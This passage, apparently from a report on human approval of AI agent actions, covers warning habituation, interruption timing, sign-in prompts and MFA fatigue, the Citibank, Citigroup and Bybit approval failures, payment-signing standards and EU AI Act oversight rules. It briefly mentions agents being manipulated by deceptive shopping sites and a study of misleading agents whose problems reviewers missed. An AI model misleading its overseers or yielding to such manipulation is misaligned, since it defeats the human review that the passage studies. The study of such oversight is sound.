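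The comparison works best for optional extras, such as the $12 of travel insurance that the agent proposed in Yan's experiment. A user who refuses the insurance still gets the trip, much as a visitor who refuses cookies still gets the page. If the insurance were already ticked in the agent's prompt, the results from cookie banners would be a reasonable guide to how many people would pay for it.

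## Security warnings, sign-in requests and distraction

Installing an app that asks for permission to delete your photos is usually a mistake, while accepting cookies isn't necessarily one. Experiments on security warnings can therefore measure something close to a detection rate. Researchers have also tested remedies for warnings that appear too often, interrupt other work, or make the dangerous option too easy to choose.

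### How repetition reduces attention

Anderson, Vance and colleagues measured habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates activity in different parts of the brain from blood flow. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply as people saw the same warnings repeatedly. It also fell for pictures of ordinary software, but by less. The researchers concluded that habituation results naturally from how the brain works, not from laziness.

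People begin to habituate to security warnings almost immediately. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found a "dramatic drop" in people's response the second time they saw a warning, a finding quoted in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). The study also found that people habituated much less to a *polymorphic* warning, which changes its appearance.

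This remedy is based on the theory that the brain stores a model of a warning the first time it appears. If the next warning matches the model, the person relies on memory and looks less closely. A warning that looks different doesn't match, so the person looks at it more closely.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested the idea over five days. Each day, 15 people lay in a scanner and saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Half the warnings looked the same every time. Each of the others appeared once a day with a symbol, once with a red background, once wobbling and once growing larger.

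People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 by the fifth. Within a day, people looked at about 0.31 fewer points each time a fixed warning came back, compared with 0.20 fewer for a changing one. Overnight, the number of points they looked at rose by 0.37, roughly half of the drop over a day's four viewings.

People who look less at a familiar warning may still recognise it at a glance and respond correctly. Participants in the first experiment also saw 260 pictures a day and had nothing at stake. Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment on people's own phones to find out whether habituation leads to worse decisions.

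### Three weeks of permission warnings

The researchers built an Android app store and told students that an unrelated organisation ran it. Every weekday for three weeks, students had to install and rank three apps from a list of ten. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper. Four were risky: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling web-browsing data.

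Students had to pass a quiz on the risky permissions before they started. The instructions told them not to install any app that requested one of these permissions, and warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day. The warning always looked the same for 55 of them and changed each time for the other 47. The changing warnings used 16 designs, half of them animated, with a new set of four every four days.

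| Warning | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

The unsafe approval rate rose from 13% to 45% with the fixed warning. With the changing warning, it rose to 24%. The final difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

The decline was slow but steady. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning multiplied the odds of refusing a risky app by about 0.973 if the warning stayed the same and 0.988 if it changed. Students saw about 71 warnings over the three weeks. Starting from odds of 87 to 13, that gives

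fixed: (87 ÷ 13) × 0.973⁷¹ ≈ 1.0, or a refusal rate of about 49%

changing: (87 ÷ 13) × 0.988⁷¹ ≈ 2.8, or a refusal rate of about 74%

These rates are close to those the researchers observed. The rates suggest that people can become habituated without seeing dozens of prompts a day, as developers do, although a similar fall also appeared within single sessions in Anthropic's tester study.

Students probably hadn't forgotten which permissions were risky. At the end, they rated their concern about the risky ones at 6.0 out of 7 and about the harmless ones at 2.0. But they had also learned that installing a risky app did no damage, and people who see many false alarms may reasonably stop worrying about them. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this explanation but point out that students with the changing warning had the same harmless experience and still refused many more risky apps.

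It is less clear whether the changing warning helped students tell risky apps from harmless ones, because the analysis covered only the 2,695 warnings that listed a risky permission. If those students also refused more harmless apps, some of the benefit came from greater suspicion of all apps. The bright colours and animations could also have helped because they were conspicuous rather than because they changed, though the fact that both groups started at 87% is some evidence against this.

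A break from warnings may also help people refuse risky apps. The odds of refusal were about 2.2 times as high after at least a day without warnings, but the evidence is borderline. The published p-value is below 0.05 only because the test was for a change in one direction. Testing for a change in either direction would give about 0.06.

People may also overlook important details in an AI agent's approval prompts, because the wording changes each time while the layout stays the same. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its message changed, only 14% noticed immediately. A bookkeeper who has approved forty payments to a supplier could miss a new account number on the next one.

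A user might become habituated to payment prompts even if they are rare. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and an fMRI experiment, found that habituation to ordinary notifications can carry over to security warnings, even when people know the difference. Making warnings look different, or making people respond to them differently, reduced the effect. An agent that uses the same box to ask about a payment and to announce that it has finished a report could therefore weaken the user's response to both.

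### Warnings that interrupt another task

People are also worse at handling a warning when they are busy doing something else. Psychologists call this *dual-task interference* and explain it in two main ways. In the *capacity-sharing* model, both tasks draw on the same limited mental resources, so each gets less. In the *bottleneck* model, some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other task is delayed or done less well. Either model could explain why someone trying to remember a number makes a poor decision about a warning.

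*More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) describes a brain-scanner experiment on security warnings that interrupt another task. Twenty-four people learned which permissions for a browser extension were dangerous. They then had five seconds to memorise a seven-digit code, which they later had to pick out from a list. A permission warning appeared either while they were still trying to remember the code or after they had chosen it. In a third version of the task, there was no code.

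People responded wrongly to 22.9% of the warnings that interrupted the memory task, 8.8% of those that came after it, and 7.4% of those that appeared without a memory task. The difference between the last two rates could easily be due to chance, so delaying the warning by a few seconds, until the task was over, removed almost all of the measurable increase in errors.

These rates correspond to 99, 38 and 32 of the 432 warnings in each version. Some of the errors may be refusals of harmless requests, which people had to accept. The experiment therefore shows that interruptions make decisions less accurate, but the rates aren't necessarily how often people approved unsafe requests.

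Interruptions also reduced activity in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain involved in recalling facts. People whose activity fell more tended to make more extra errors when interrupted, and the fall accounted for about a quarter of the variation in these extra errors between people. This fits the idea that interruptions made it harder to remember which permissions were dangerous, although a correlation among 24 people can't establish the cause.

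For a more realistic test, Jenkins and colleagues recruited 856 people online to watch a 30-second video, describe it on another website and copy a confirmation code. During the task, the Chrome browser displayed a message offering to remove unwanted software. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the message at one of nine moments, which they had chosen with help from security engineers at Google.

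| When the message appeared | People who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
| While waiting for a file to process | 24.5% |
| After the video | 43.8% |
| When the first page loaded | 44.8% |
| When switching websites | 46.3% |
| While moving the mouse to close the page | 74.5% |
| While typing | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
| While copying the code | 87.2% |

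People did significantly better when the message appeared at any of the good moments than at any of the bad ones, even after the researchers accounted for how long it had been on the screen. They did best when they had nothing to do but wait.

However, the experiment measured whether people responded, not whether they made a good decision. Someone who clicked "Dismiss" without reading the message counted as having responded. Jenkins and colleagues counted dismissals because some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message on suspicion that it was itself malicious, which was a thoughtful response. In the main test, people moved the mouse more slowly and less directly at the better moments, which suggests they were considering the message and not just clearing it away.

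According to BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, software companies didn't time their warnings like this when the study came out. The researchers recommend it only for messages that can wait. Many approval prompts can wait, because an enforced prompt holds the action until the person answers. If the bookkeeper is typing an email when her agent proposes paying a bill, the software could wait until she sends the email to show the prompt. This would delay the payment by a few minutes, but she wouldn't have to decide while writing.

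The agent would also stop working for those few minutes, which matters more for a developer who wants a job finished. Showing several requests together would reduce interruptions, but people might habituate to the resulting run of similar prompts. Neither Jenkins nor Vance tested this trade-off.

Prompts are harder to time well on a phone, because the software may detect that the screen is unlocked but not that the user is crossing a road. More recent research on phones has found mixed effects of distraction. *Mobile Advertising in Distracted Environments* reports a series of laboratory experiments with a phone app that showed pop-up ads while people did another task. When there were other distractions, people who paid more attention to the task also responded better to the ads that interrupted it. How strongly the two were related depended on how widely the surroundings spread people's attention.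 Temple University's Fox School, where one of the researchers works, adds that distracted people tired of the ads less quickly.

This doesn't contradict Jenkins and colleagues, because ads and approval prompts have different purposes. An ad can succeed if someone notices the brand, but an approval prompt succeeds only if the person judges the request correctly. If distracted people are more open to a pop-up's suggestion, they might be more likely to approve a bad payment, though the experiments didn't test approvals.

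### Browser warnings in everyday use

Laboratory experiments gave browser warnings a poor reputation. In a 2009 study, 55% to 100% of participants clicked through warnings, depending on the browser and website. But when other researchers repeated the study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced their decision, because they felt safe there or wanted to complete the task. Anthropic's testers were also working on someone else's project, so they may have had similar reasons to approve.

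In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how people responded to browser warnings in ordinary use. They collected records of 25.4 million malware, phishing and SSL warnings in Firefox and Chrome during May and June 2013. Malware warnings were for websites that might install harmful software, and phishing warnings were for websites that might imitate another site to steal information. SSL warnings appeared when the browser couldn't confirm that its connection to a website was secure.

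| Warning | Share that users clicked through | Clicks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | About a tenth | 1 |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | About a quarter | 2 |
| Firefox, SSL | 33.0% | 3 |
| Chrome, SSL | 70.2% | 1 |

People heeded most warnings of most kinds, and they had good reason to treat the kinds differently. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, but an SSL warning often appeared because someone had misconfigured a legitimate website. A person who clicks through an SSL warning may be careless or may have correctly guessed that nothing is wrong.

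Firefox users clicked through malware warnings less often than Chrome users, even though Firefox required one click and Chrome required two, so the number of clicks doesn't explain the whole pattern. For SSL warnings, repetition may explain part of the difference between the browsers. Firefox saved a user's decision about a website by default, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. A Chrome user who returned daily to one badly configured website could therefore add many clicks to the total.

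To isolate the effect of design, Google's researchers showed different warnings to people using the same browser. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Almuhimedi, 2014) describes a test of six designs across 130,754 warnings. When Chrome showed a copy of Firefox's warning, the share of users who turned back rose from about 30% to 44%. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues) attributes between a third and a half of the difference between the two browsers' rates to design.

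### Following a warning without understanding it

Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's warning. They mainly wanted people to understand the danger, but if that failed, they wanted people to turn back anyway.

The redesigned warning left out technical terms to make it easier to understand. The old text described a security certificate whose issuer the operating system didn't trust. The new heading was "Your connection is not private", followed by one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. The text's reading level fell from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade on a standard readability formula.

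To get people to turn back, Felt and colleagues used what they call *opinionated design*, which makes the recommended choice stand out. A bright blue button led back to safety. To continue, the user had to open a section labelled "Advanced" and then click a plain grey link. The researchers suggest that hiding the unsafe option works partly because it takes effort to find, partly because people infer that the browser advises against it, and partly because people spend longer looking at the warning.

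This is much the same technique as moving "reject all" to the second screen of a cookie banner, but here the designer uses it to protect the user. It also has a similar drawback. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers were concerned some people might not notice the "Advanced" button.

In a field experiment, 30.9% of people heeded the old browser security warning and 58.3% heeded a new one. Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success* reported that another new design did hardly better than the old one, at 32.1%. Each group included more than 4,000 warnings, according to Felt's slides, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise to 58.3%. After Google released the successful design to all Chrome users, the share who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%.

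The new warning text barely improved understanding. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 short survey responses about the texts of several browsers' warnings, with questions that included the source of the threat and which data was at risk. People understood the source of the threat slightly better with the new text, but comprehension was low for every warning, so many people were turning back without knowing what they were avoiding.

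For a browser, getting people to turn back without understanding the warning is a reasonable compromise. They can usually visit another website or try again later, and they don't need to understand encryption to be safe. This works less well for approving AI actions when most requests are harmless, because people who don't understand a request can't tell whether to refuse it.

A rough calculation shows the problem. In terms of signal detection, the rise from 30.9% to 58.3% is a shift of about 0.71 standard deviations towards turning back. Suppose that a bookkeeper refuses 50% of fraudulent bills and 5% of genuine ones, and that a prominent Refuse button shifts her criterion by the same amount without improving her judgement. She would then refuse

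fraudulent bills: z(0.50) + 0.71 = 0.71, or about 76%

genuine bills: z(0.05) + 0.71 ≈ −0.94, or about 17%

If 1 bill in 1,000 is fraudulent, the new button would delay roughly 480 more genuine bills for every extra fraud she caught. It would be far more useful on prompts that an automated check had already flagged as suspicious, because a larger share of those bills would be fraudulent.

Chrome's users weren't all oblivious before the redesign, however. Akhawe and Felt found that the share who clicked through an SSL warning varied with the type of error, which suggests that some of them read the details. In Firefox, about a fifth of those who continued also unticked the box that would have made the browser remember their decision permanently. Yet technically skilled users seemed to ignore warnings more often, perhaps because they thought they could recognise a false alarm. (The researchers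 identified them by their use of test versions of the browsers, which is only an approximate measure of skill.)

### Sign-in requests on a phone

Sign-in requests are the everyday prompts that most resemble an AI agent's request for approval on a phone. Many employers require a second check after an employee enters a password. An app on her phone shows a sign-in request, and she taps Approve or Deny. If somebody else enters her password, she gets the same request.

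Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try when they aren't signing in. Anthropic's testers did far worse with dangerous commands, probably largely because commands are harder to check. An employee who gets a sign-in request while eating lunch knows at once that she isn't signing in, but a developer has to work out what a command will do.

Even 1% can be too many. If an outsider has the passwords of 100 employees and each gets one request, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will approve:

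1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The outsider can also send one person request after request, hoping that she will approve one by mistake or to make them stop. Security specialists call this tactic *MFA fatigue*, after multi-factor authentication, which means requiring more than a password to sign in. If she had an independent 1% chance of approving each request, she would have about an 18% chance of approving at least one out of 20. The real figure could be higher if she gets tired of refusing, or lower if the repetition makes her suspicious.

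*Number matching* makes these accidental approvals much harder. After the employee enters her password on a computer, the sign-in screen shows a short number. She has to type that number on her phone instead of tapping Approve. If someone else started the sign-in, the number is on that person's screen, so she doesn't know what to type. A random guess at a two-digit number would be right about once in 100 tries.

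In October 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommended number matching for organisations that send sign-in requests to phones and can't yet adopt a stronger, *phishing-resistant* method, such as a physical security key that works only with the genuine website. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for sign-in notifications in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

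Number matching works because the request doesn't contain the number needed to approve it. Even an employee who approves every request out of habit, without reading it carefully, can't approve one she didn't start unless she guesses the number or gets it from somebody.

That exception is why CISA treats number matching as a second-best method. A fraudster can pose as technical support and tell her the number, or lead her to an imitation of the sign-in page that displays it. Entering the right number is evidence only that the person with the phone has received information from the sign-in screen, usually because she is sitting in front of it.

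Typing a code to approve an action is no evidence that a person has judged what will happen next. Suppose a bookkeeper's AI agent proposes a $2,000 payment, and her firm's software makes her type a number from her computer into her phone. This would stop her from approving the payment by accident while her phone is in her pocket, but she could copy the number in two seconds without checking the supplier's account. Typing Claude Code's five-letter code for chat apps is even weaker evidence, because the code arrives with the request and she doesn't have to look at another screen.

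The software could instead ask for something she can find only by checking. For example, it could hide the last four digits of the account number in the agent's proposal and ask her to type them from last year's invoice. If the fraudster had replaced the account number, her answer wouldn't match and the software would hold the payment. This would take longer than tapping Allow, so it would make sense only for large payments or new account details. It would also catch only this kind of fraud. If the account number was right but the firm had never ordered the paper, the payment would still go through.

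## Mistaken payments at Citigroup and Bybit

Banks and exchanges require trained staff to approve large payments, and sometimes two or three people have to agree. In three cases, the staff approved a disastrous payment or trade. None of the cases involved an AI agent, but they show what people can miss on an approval screen even when hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake. The cases are well known because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such reviewers catch errors.

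### The payment to Revlon's lenders

The cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016, and Citibank, Citigroup's main bank, passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It sent the interest, but also about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole outstanding principal, according to Midpage's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2022), a summary of the appeal decision.

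The bank's payment software, Flexcube, had no simple way to pay only the interest. As Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. They then had to direct the principal to a *wash account*, an internal Citibank account, to keep it from leaving the bank.

Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* reproduces the payment form, which shows an internal account entered next to the word PRINCIPAL. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, found that staff also had to enter this wash account in two other fields, FRONT and FUND, and they hadn't. The bank's manual listed all three fields, but to someone who saw only the form, the PRINCIPAL entry looked right, and there was little reason to think that FRONT and FUND affected the principal.

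According to Furman's opinion, one person entered the payment, a second checked it, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three believed that filling in PRINCIPAL was enough. The manager's approval read, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

Flexcube also warned that funds would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount. Staff would have expected the same warning if they had filled in the form correctly, because the interest was supposed to leave. If the warning had shown the total of about $900 million, they would have seen a figure about 115 times what they expected.

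Citibank found the mistake the next day and recovered about $385 million. In February 2021, Furman ruled that the remaining lenders could keep roughly $500 million, but an appeals court overturned his ruling in September 2022.

### Why the second and third reviewers didn't help

Extra reviewers help if they make different mistakes. Suppose that a share *c* of harmful payments look right to every reviewer, and that each reviewer independently misses a share *m* of the rest. Then *n* reviewers together miss

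c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

In an invented example, each reviewer misses half of all harmful payments. If their mistakes are independent (c = 0 and m = 1/2), three reviewers together miss only 12.5%. But if 40% of harmful payments look right to everyone and each reviewer independently misses a sixth of the others, one reviewer still misses 50% and three together miss about 40%, so the second and third reviewers help much less.

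The Revlon payment looked right to anyone who thought the PRINCIPAL field controlled the principal. A fourth person with the same belief would have approved it too, however carefully they read the form. People may also check less carefully when they know somebody else has checked, but the shared misunderstanding is enough to explain this mistake.

The manager would have been a more useful check if, before looking at the form, he had worked out how much money should leave the bank and then compared that amount with the total Flexcube was about to send. He could have done this without knowing what FRONT and FUND meant, but he would have needed a screen that showed the total.

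### A $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company made a mistake with a screen that did show the total. Two UK regulators investigated, and their findings are in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). (The second regulator is part of the Bank of England and supervises large banks and investment firms.)

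The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's order. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to roughly $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader then went through three screens:

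| Screen | What it showed | What the trader clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Order form | −58,000,000 in the field that the trader checked, and the correct total in several others | "Execute" |
| Trade Limit Warning | The first 18 of 711 warnings | "Override soft warnings" |
| Final Trade Confirmation | 291 orders worth about $196 billion | "OK" |

The order form normally calculated the figure by multiplying the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. The form showed −58 million, which by coincidence matched the 58 million the trader expected, apart from the minus sign.

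The second screen was a pop-up that listed every limit the order had broken. Most of the 711 warnings were *soft blocks*, which a trader can override, but the Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 *hard blocks*, which a trader can't. To read them all, the trader would have had to scroll through about 40 screens of 18 lines each, but one click overrode all the soft blocks.

The most relevant warning, about the total value of the order, was at the bottom of the list. Even someone who scrolled down to it would have learned only that the total couldn't be determined for lack of market data.

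The number of warnings was itself a sign of the error. The soft limits were $50 million for a single stock and $100 million for the whole order. The intended $58 million order, spread over 349 stocks, averaged about $166,000 per stock, so it should have triggered few warnings, if any. Whether 711 warnings looked alarming would depend on how many the trader usually saw.

The FCA said the pop-up was poorly designed and faulted the firm for letting traders dismiss the warnings without scrolling. I expect forced scrolling would help only a little, since people can scroll through 40 screens without reading them. A single line comparing the order with the desk's usual size would have been much easier to use.

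The third screen is harder to blame on bad design. It had a short table with two figures, the number of orders and their total value, and the total was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader still clicked "OK", so showing the right number in plain view just before the decision wasn't enough to prevent the mistake. The trader may have already checked the size on the order form and treated the confirmation as a formality, but this is a guess.

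Having the trader type the intended total before seeing the confirmation might have worked better. The trader knew the total should be $58 million, so software could have compared that with $196 billion and stopped the order. This check doesn't depend on anyone noticing a large number, but it would fail if the person had the wrong total in mind.

### What limited the damage

The hard blocks cancelled 58 of the stock orders, worth $248 billion, before the confirmation appeared. Another seven orders, worth about $7 billion, failed at the next stage. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which began selling the shares in small slices over the day. Other controls suspended many of these orders as they ran. By the time the trader cancelled everything at 9:10 a.m., 14 minutes after the order went through, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended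 amount. Several European share indices dropped briefly at the same time.

Two teams were supposed to watch for this. The first was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The second used a system that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The second team emailed the first at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

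The trader discovered the mistake while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The firm's risk system showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive exposure of $1.075 billion. The system calculated exposure from the firm's actual positions, so it didn't repeat the misleading figure on the form the trader had filled in.

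Citigroup had already had a similar monitoring problem on a smaller scale. In May 2018, a client wanted the firm to record a purchase and a matching sale of about 3.5 million shares. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too big. Staff saw the alert for the purchase and resubmitted part of that order, but they didn't see the alert for the sale until the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that the monitoring system didn't rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them one after another.

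The 2022 mistake led to a loss of $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling.

The regulators put less weight on the trader's carelessness than on the lack of a hard block. Citigroup's New York desk had capped the total value of an order since 2013, but its London desk had no such limit. After the incident, the firm introduced a $4 billion limit in London. That would have stopped the $444 billion order whatever the trader clicked, but it would still let through a mistake 68 times the size of the intended order. A tighter limit would catch more mistakes but also hold up more genuine trades.

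### The Bybit transfer

Citigroup's staff could in principle have found the error on their screens, whereas the screen used by staff at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, displayed false information.

On February 21, 2025, Bybit was moving some of its ether, a digital currency, from a *cold wallet*, which stores currency offline for safety, to a *hot wallet* for everyday use. Bybit (2025) described the transfer as routine and scheduled. Ben Zhou, the chief executive, and two other executives had to approve it, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report syndicated in the Oman Observer.

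Zhou was at home in Singapore, finishing some work, when he approved the transfer on his computer. About half an hour later, the chief financial officer called to tell him that the ether was gone. The approval had given thieves control of the wallet. News reports that day put the loss at over $1.4 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts it at approximately $1.5 billion and attributes the theft to North Korea.

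In a post quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), Bybit said the attackers had manipulated the approval screen, which was "displaying the correct address" while the transaction did something else. This is Bybit's own account of its failure, and the company has an obvious interest in describing the attack as sophisticated. Zhou accepted some responsibility, though, telling the New York Times that he should have paid more attention to this part of the company's security.

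Requiring three approvals protects an exchange against one dishonest or careless executive, but much less against a false display that all three rely on. In the formula above, a transfer disguised this way belongs to the share *c* that looks right to everyone.

### Approving something unreadable

People approve transactions on Ethereum, the network that ether runs on, with a *digital signature*. A program combines the exact contents of the transaction with a secret key to produce a signature, which proves that the key's holder signed those contents. Changing a single character of the contents makes the signature invalid. But the signature doesn't prove that the person knew what the contents meant.

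The contents are often unreadable. For example, a $2,000 payment in a digital currency counted in millionths of a dollar might contain the amount as `77359400`, which is 2,000,000,000 in base 16. The recipient is another long string, and a code in front of both identifies the type of action. Most people can't tell from this whether they are paying a supplier or handing over control of their account, and approving it anyway is called *blind signing*.

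*Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced a remedy proposed by a group that includes the Ethereum Foundation, wallet developers and security firms. (A wallet is the app or device a person signs with.) An application's developer writes a *descriptor*, a file that specifies what each part of a transaction means. The wallet uses this file to turn the transaction's code into text such as "Send $2,000 to Northside Paper".

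A wrong descriptor would be worse than none, because people would trust it. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* describes two standards. ERC-7730 sets the format of the descriptors, and ERC-8176 lets independent reviewers vouch for their accuracy. Anyone can submit a descriptor to a public registry, and each wallet chooses which reviewers to trust, so two wallets could treat the same transaction differently.

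Bruikman cites the Bybit theft as an example of the losses that blind signing contributes to. Readable text alone wouldn't have been enough at Bybit, where the screen was already readable but wrong. Readable text would help most on a separate device that decodes the real transaction independently. Bruikman says that people already use such devices for high-risk transfers, but that the details often appear in a form only experts can interpret. If the device showed a plain description instead, an ordinary user could see when it didn't match the computer screen.

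People would still have to look at the screen, however clear it was. The trader at Citigroup had a readable total, and in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved about a quarter of harmful proposals even with the clearest screen.

### A code tied to the amount and the payee

An EU rule addresses part of this problem for many online payments. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which banks call *dynamic linking*, requires that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

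Suppose that the bookkeeper's firm has a European bank and that her agent prepares a €2,000 transfer to Northside Paper. Her banking app shows the amount and the payee, and she confirms with her fingerprint. The app might then calculate

code = f(secret key, €2,000, Northside Paper's account)

where f is a function whose result nobody can work out without the key. If malicious software changes the amount to €20,000 on the way to the bank, the code no longer matches and the bank has to refuse the payment. The same happens if the software substitutes another account.

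This rule ties an approval to what the payment will do, unlike number matching for sign-ins, which ties it to one sign-in attempt. The rule resembles Hossain and colleagues' principle of binding a review to the exact action. It also requires banks to protect the information the payer sees. This matters because a valid signature is little use if the screen shows one transaction and the person signs another, as happened at Bybit.

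The code can't show that the payment should be made. If a fraudster put his own account number on the invoice and the agent copied it, the bookkeeper's code will be tied to his account. The code will pass every check, and the bank will send him €2,000. A separate EU rule on instant payments requires banks to compare the payee's name with the name on the account, which could stop this fraud if she acts on the mismatch. The code also can't show whether she read the screen before touching the sensor.

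Dynamic linking would not have stopped the mistakes at Citigroup either, because nobody altered the Revlon payment or the share order after staff approved them. The software carried out the instructions staff had entered, and the trader even confirmed the total.

The protection is weaker when the bookkeeper pays forty invoices together. For a batch, the rule requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees, but not to how much each payee gets. If software moved €1,000 from one supplier to another, the total and the list of payees would stay the same. A bank can choose to protect the individual amounts too. Banks can also skip the full check for some payments, including small ones and payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted. Marking a payee as trusted is a bit like choosing "don't ask again" in Claude Code, so the bookkeeper should be more careful when she does it.

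### Signed mandates for an agent's purchases

The EU rule depends on a person being there to see the amount and the payee. Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases made by AI agents. According to AP2's documentation, existing payment systems are built on the assumption that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, which no longer holds when an agent makes the purchase. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, says these systems also provide little evidence of what the user wanted the agent to do. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance and added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

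AP2 records the user's permission in *mandates*, digital documents with signatures that reveal any later change. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two linked kinds, a *checkout mandate* for what the agent buys and a *payment mandate* for the payment. Each has an *open* stage, which sets limits, and a *closed* stage, which describes a particular purchase.

As an invented example, suppose the bookkeeper wants ten boxes of printer paper for no more than $120 by Friday, and doesn't want to be asked again. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a guide from a payments company, describes how such a purchase works:

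1. The bookkeeper signs open mandates that contain her limits. They also identify her agent's key, so that another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the job allows.
2. The agent finds ten boxes for $110. It signs closed mandates for this order with its own key, without going back to her.
3. The other parties to the payment receive both sets of mandates and check the order against every limit. An order for $150 would fail.

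AP2 itself doesn't move the money. If the mandates pass, an ordinary payment method such as a card does that.

The signatures show that the bookkeeper set these limits and that the agent stayed within them, but not that the agent bought the right thing. If she forgot to specify the paper size, the agent could buy ten boxes that don't fit the printer, and the order would pass. It would also pass if a manipulative website led the agent to pay $119 for paper that costs $90 elsewhere. When Tang and colleagues tested an agent on such websites, it didn't always avoid the manipulation.

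Nobody asks her about the order later, so the protection depends on how carefully she sets the limits. A mandate for "office supplies, up to $10,000, from any shop" would be valid but would stop very little, like the broad allow-rules that many Claude Code users create.

Skipping the later review can be sensible when the limit is tight. Suppose the rate of harm, gain in detection and $0.50 reading cost are the same as for the bookkeeper's bills. If the most she can lose is $120, reading the order saves at most $0.06 on average, so she should skip it. With a limit of $10,000, reading it could save up to $5 on average, so she should ask to see the order first.

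If she wants to see it, she can approve the final order herself. Her signature then covers a specific basket and price. This is closer to the EU rule, but she can still sign without reading, as she can under that rule.

AP2's specification also describes how mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute. If the agent spent $150, the bookkeeper could point to her $120 limit. But the record could count against her if the shopping software had filled in a default limit of $500 and she had pressed Sign without noticing. The mandate would show a valid instruction to spend up to $500, and the signature would look the same as if she had chosen the figure herself.

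## Legal requirements and design principles for approval

A signed mandate can prove that a bookkeeper approved a purchase, but not that she reviewed it. EU and UK law require more than a formal approval for some decisions, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Their rules on human review also don't cover most of the commands, payments and deletions that AI agents propose.

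### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and interpret, disregard, or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar.

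The Act mentions automation bias by name and requires the company to enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

Being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily protect people from it. In Li and colleagues' study of misleading agents, people who were confident they could spot problems noticed no more of them than others did. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the company that supplies the system, while the employer sets their workload and deadlines. Laux and Ruschemeier call this division asymmetric in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

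The words "in a safe state" matter more for agents than for systems that only give advice. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving a folder, some files may be in the old place and some in the new one. An agent can reduce this problem by asking for approval before a group of linked changes rather than partway through it.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

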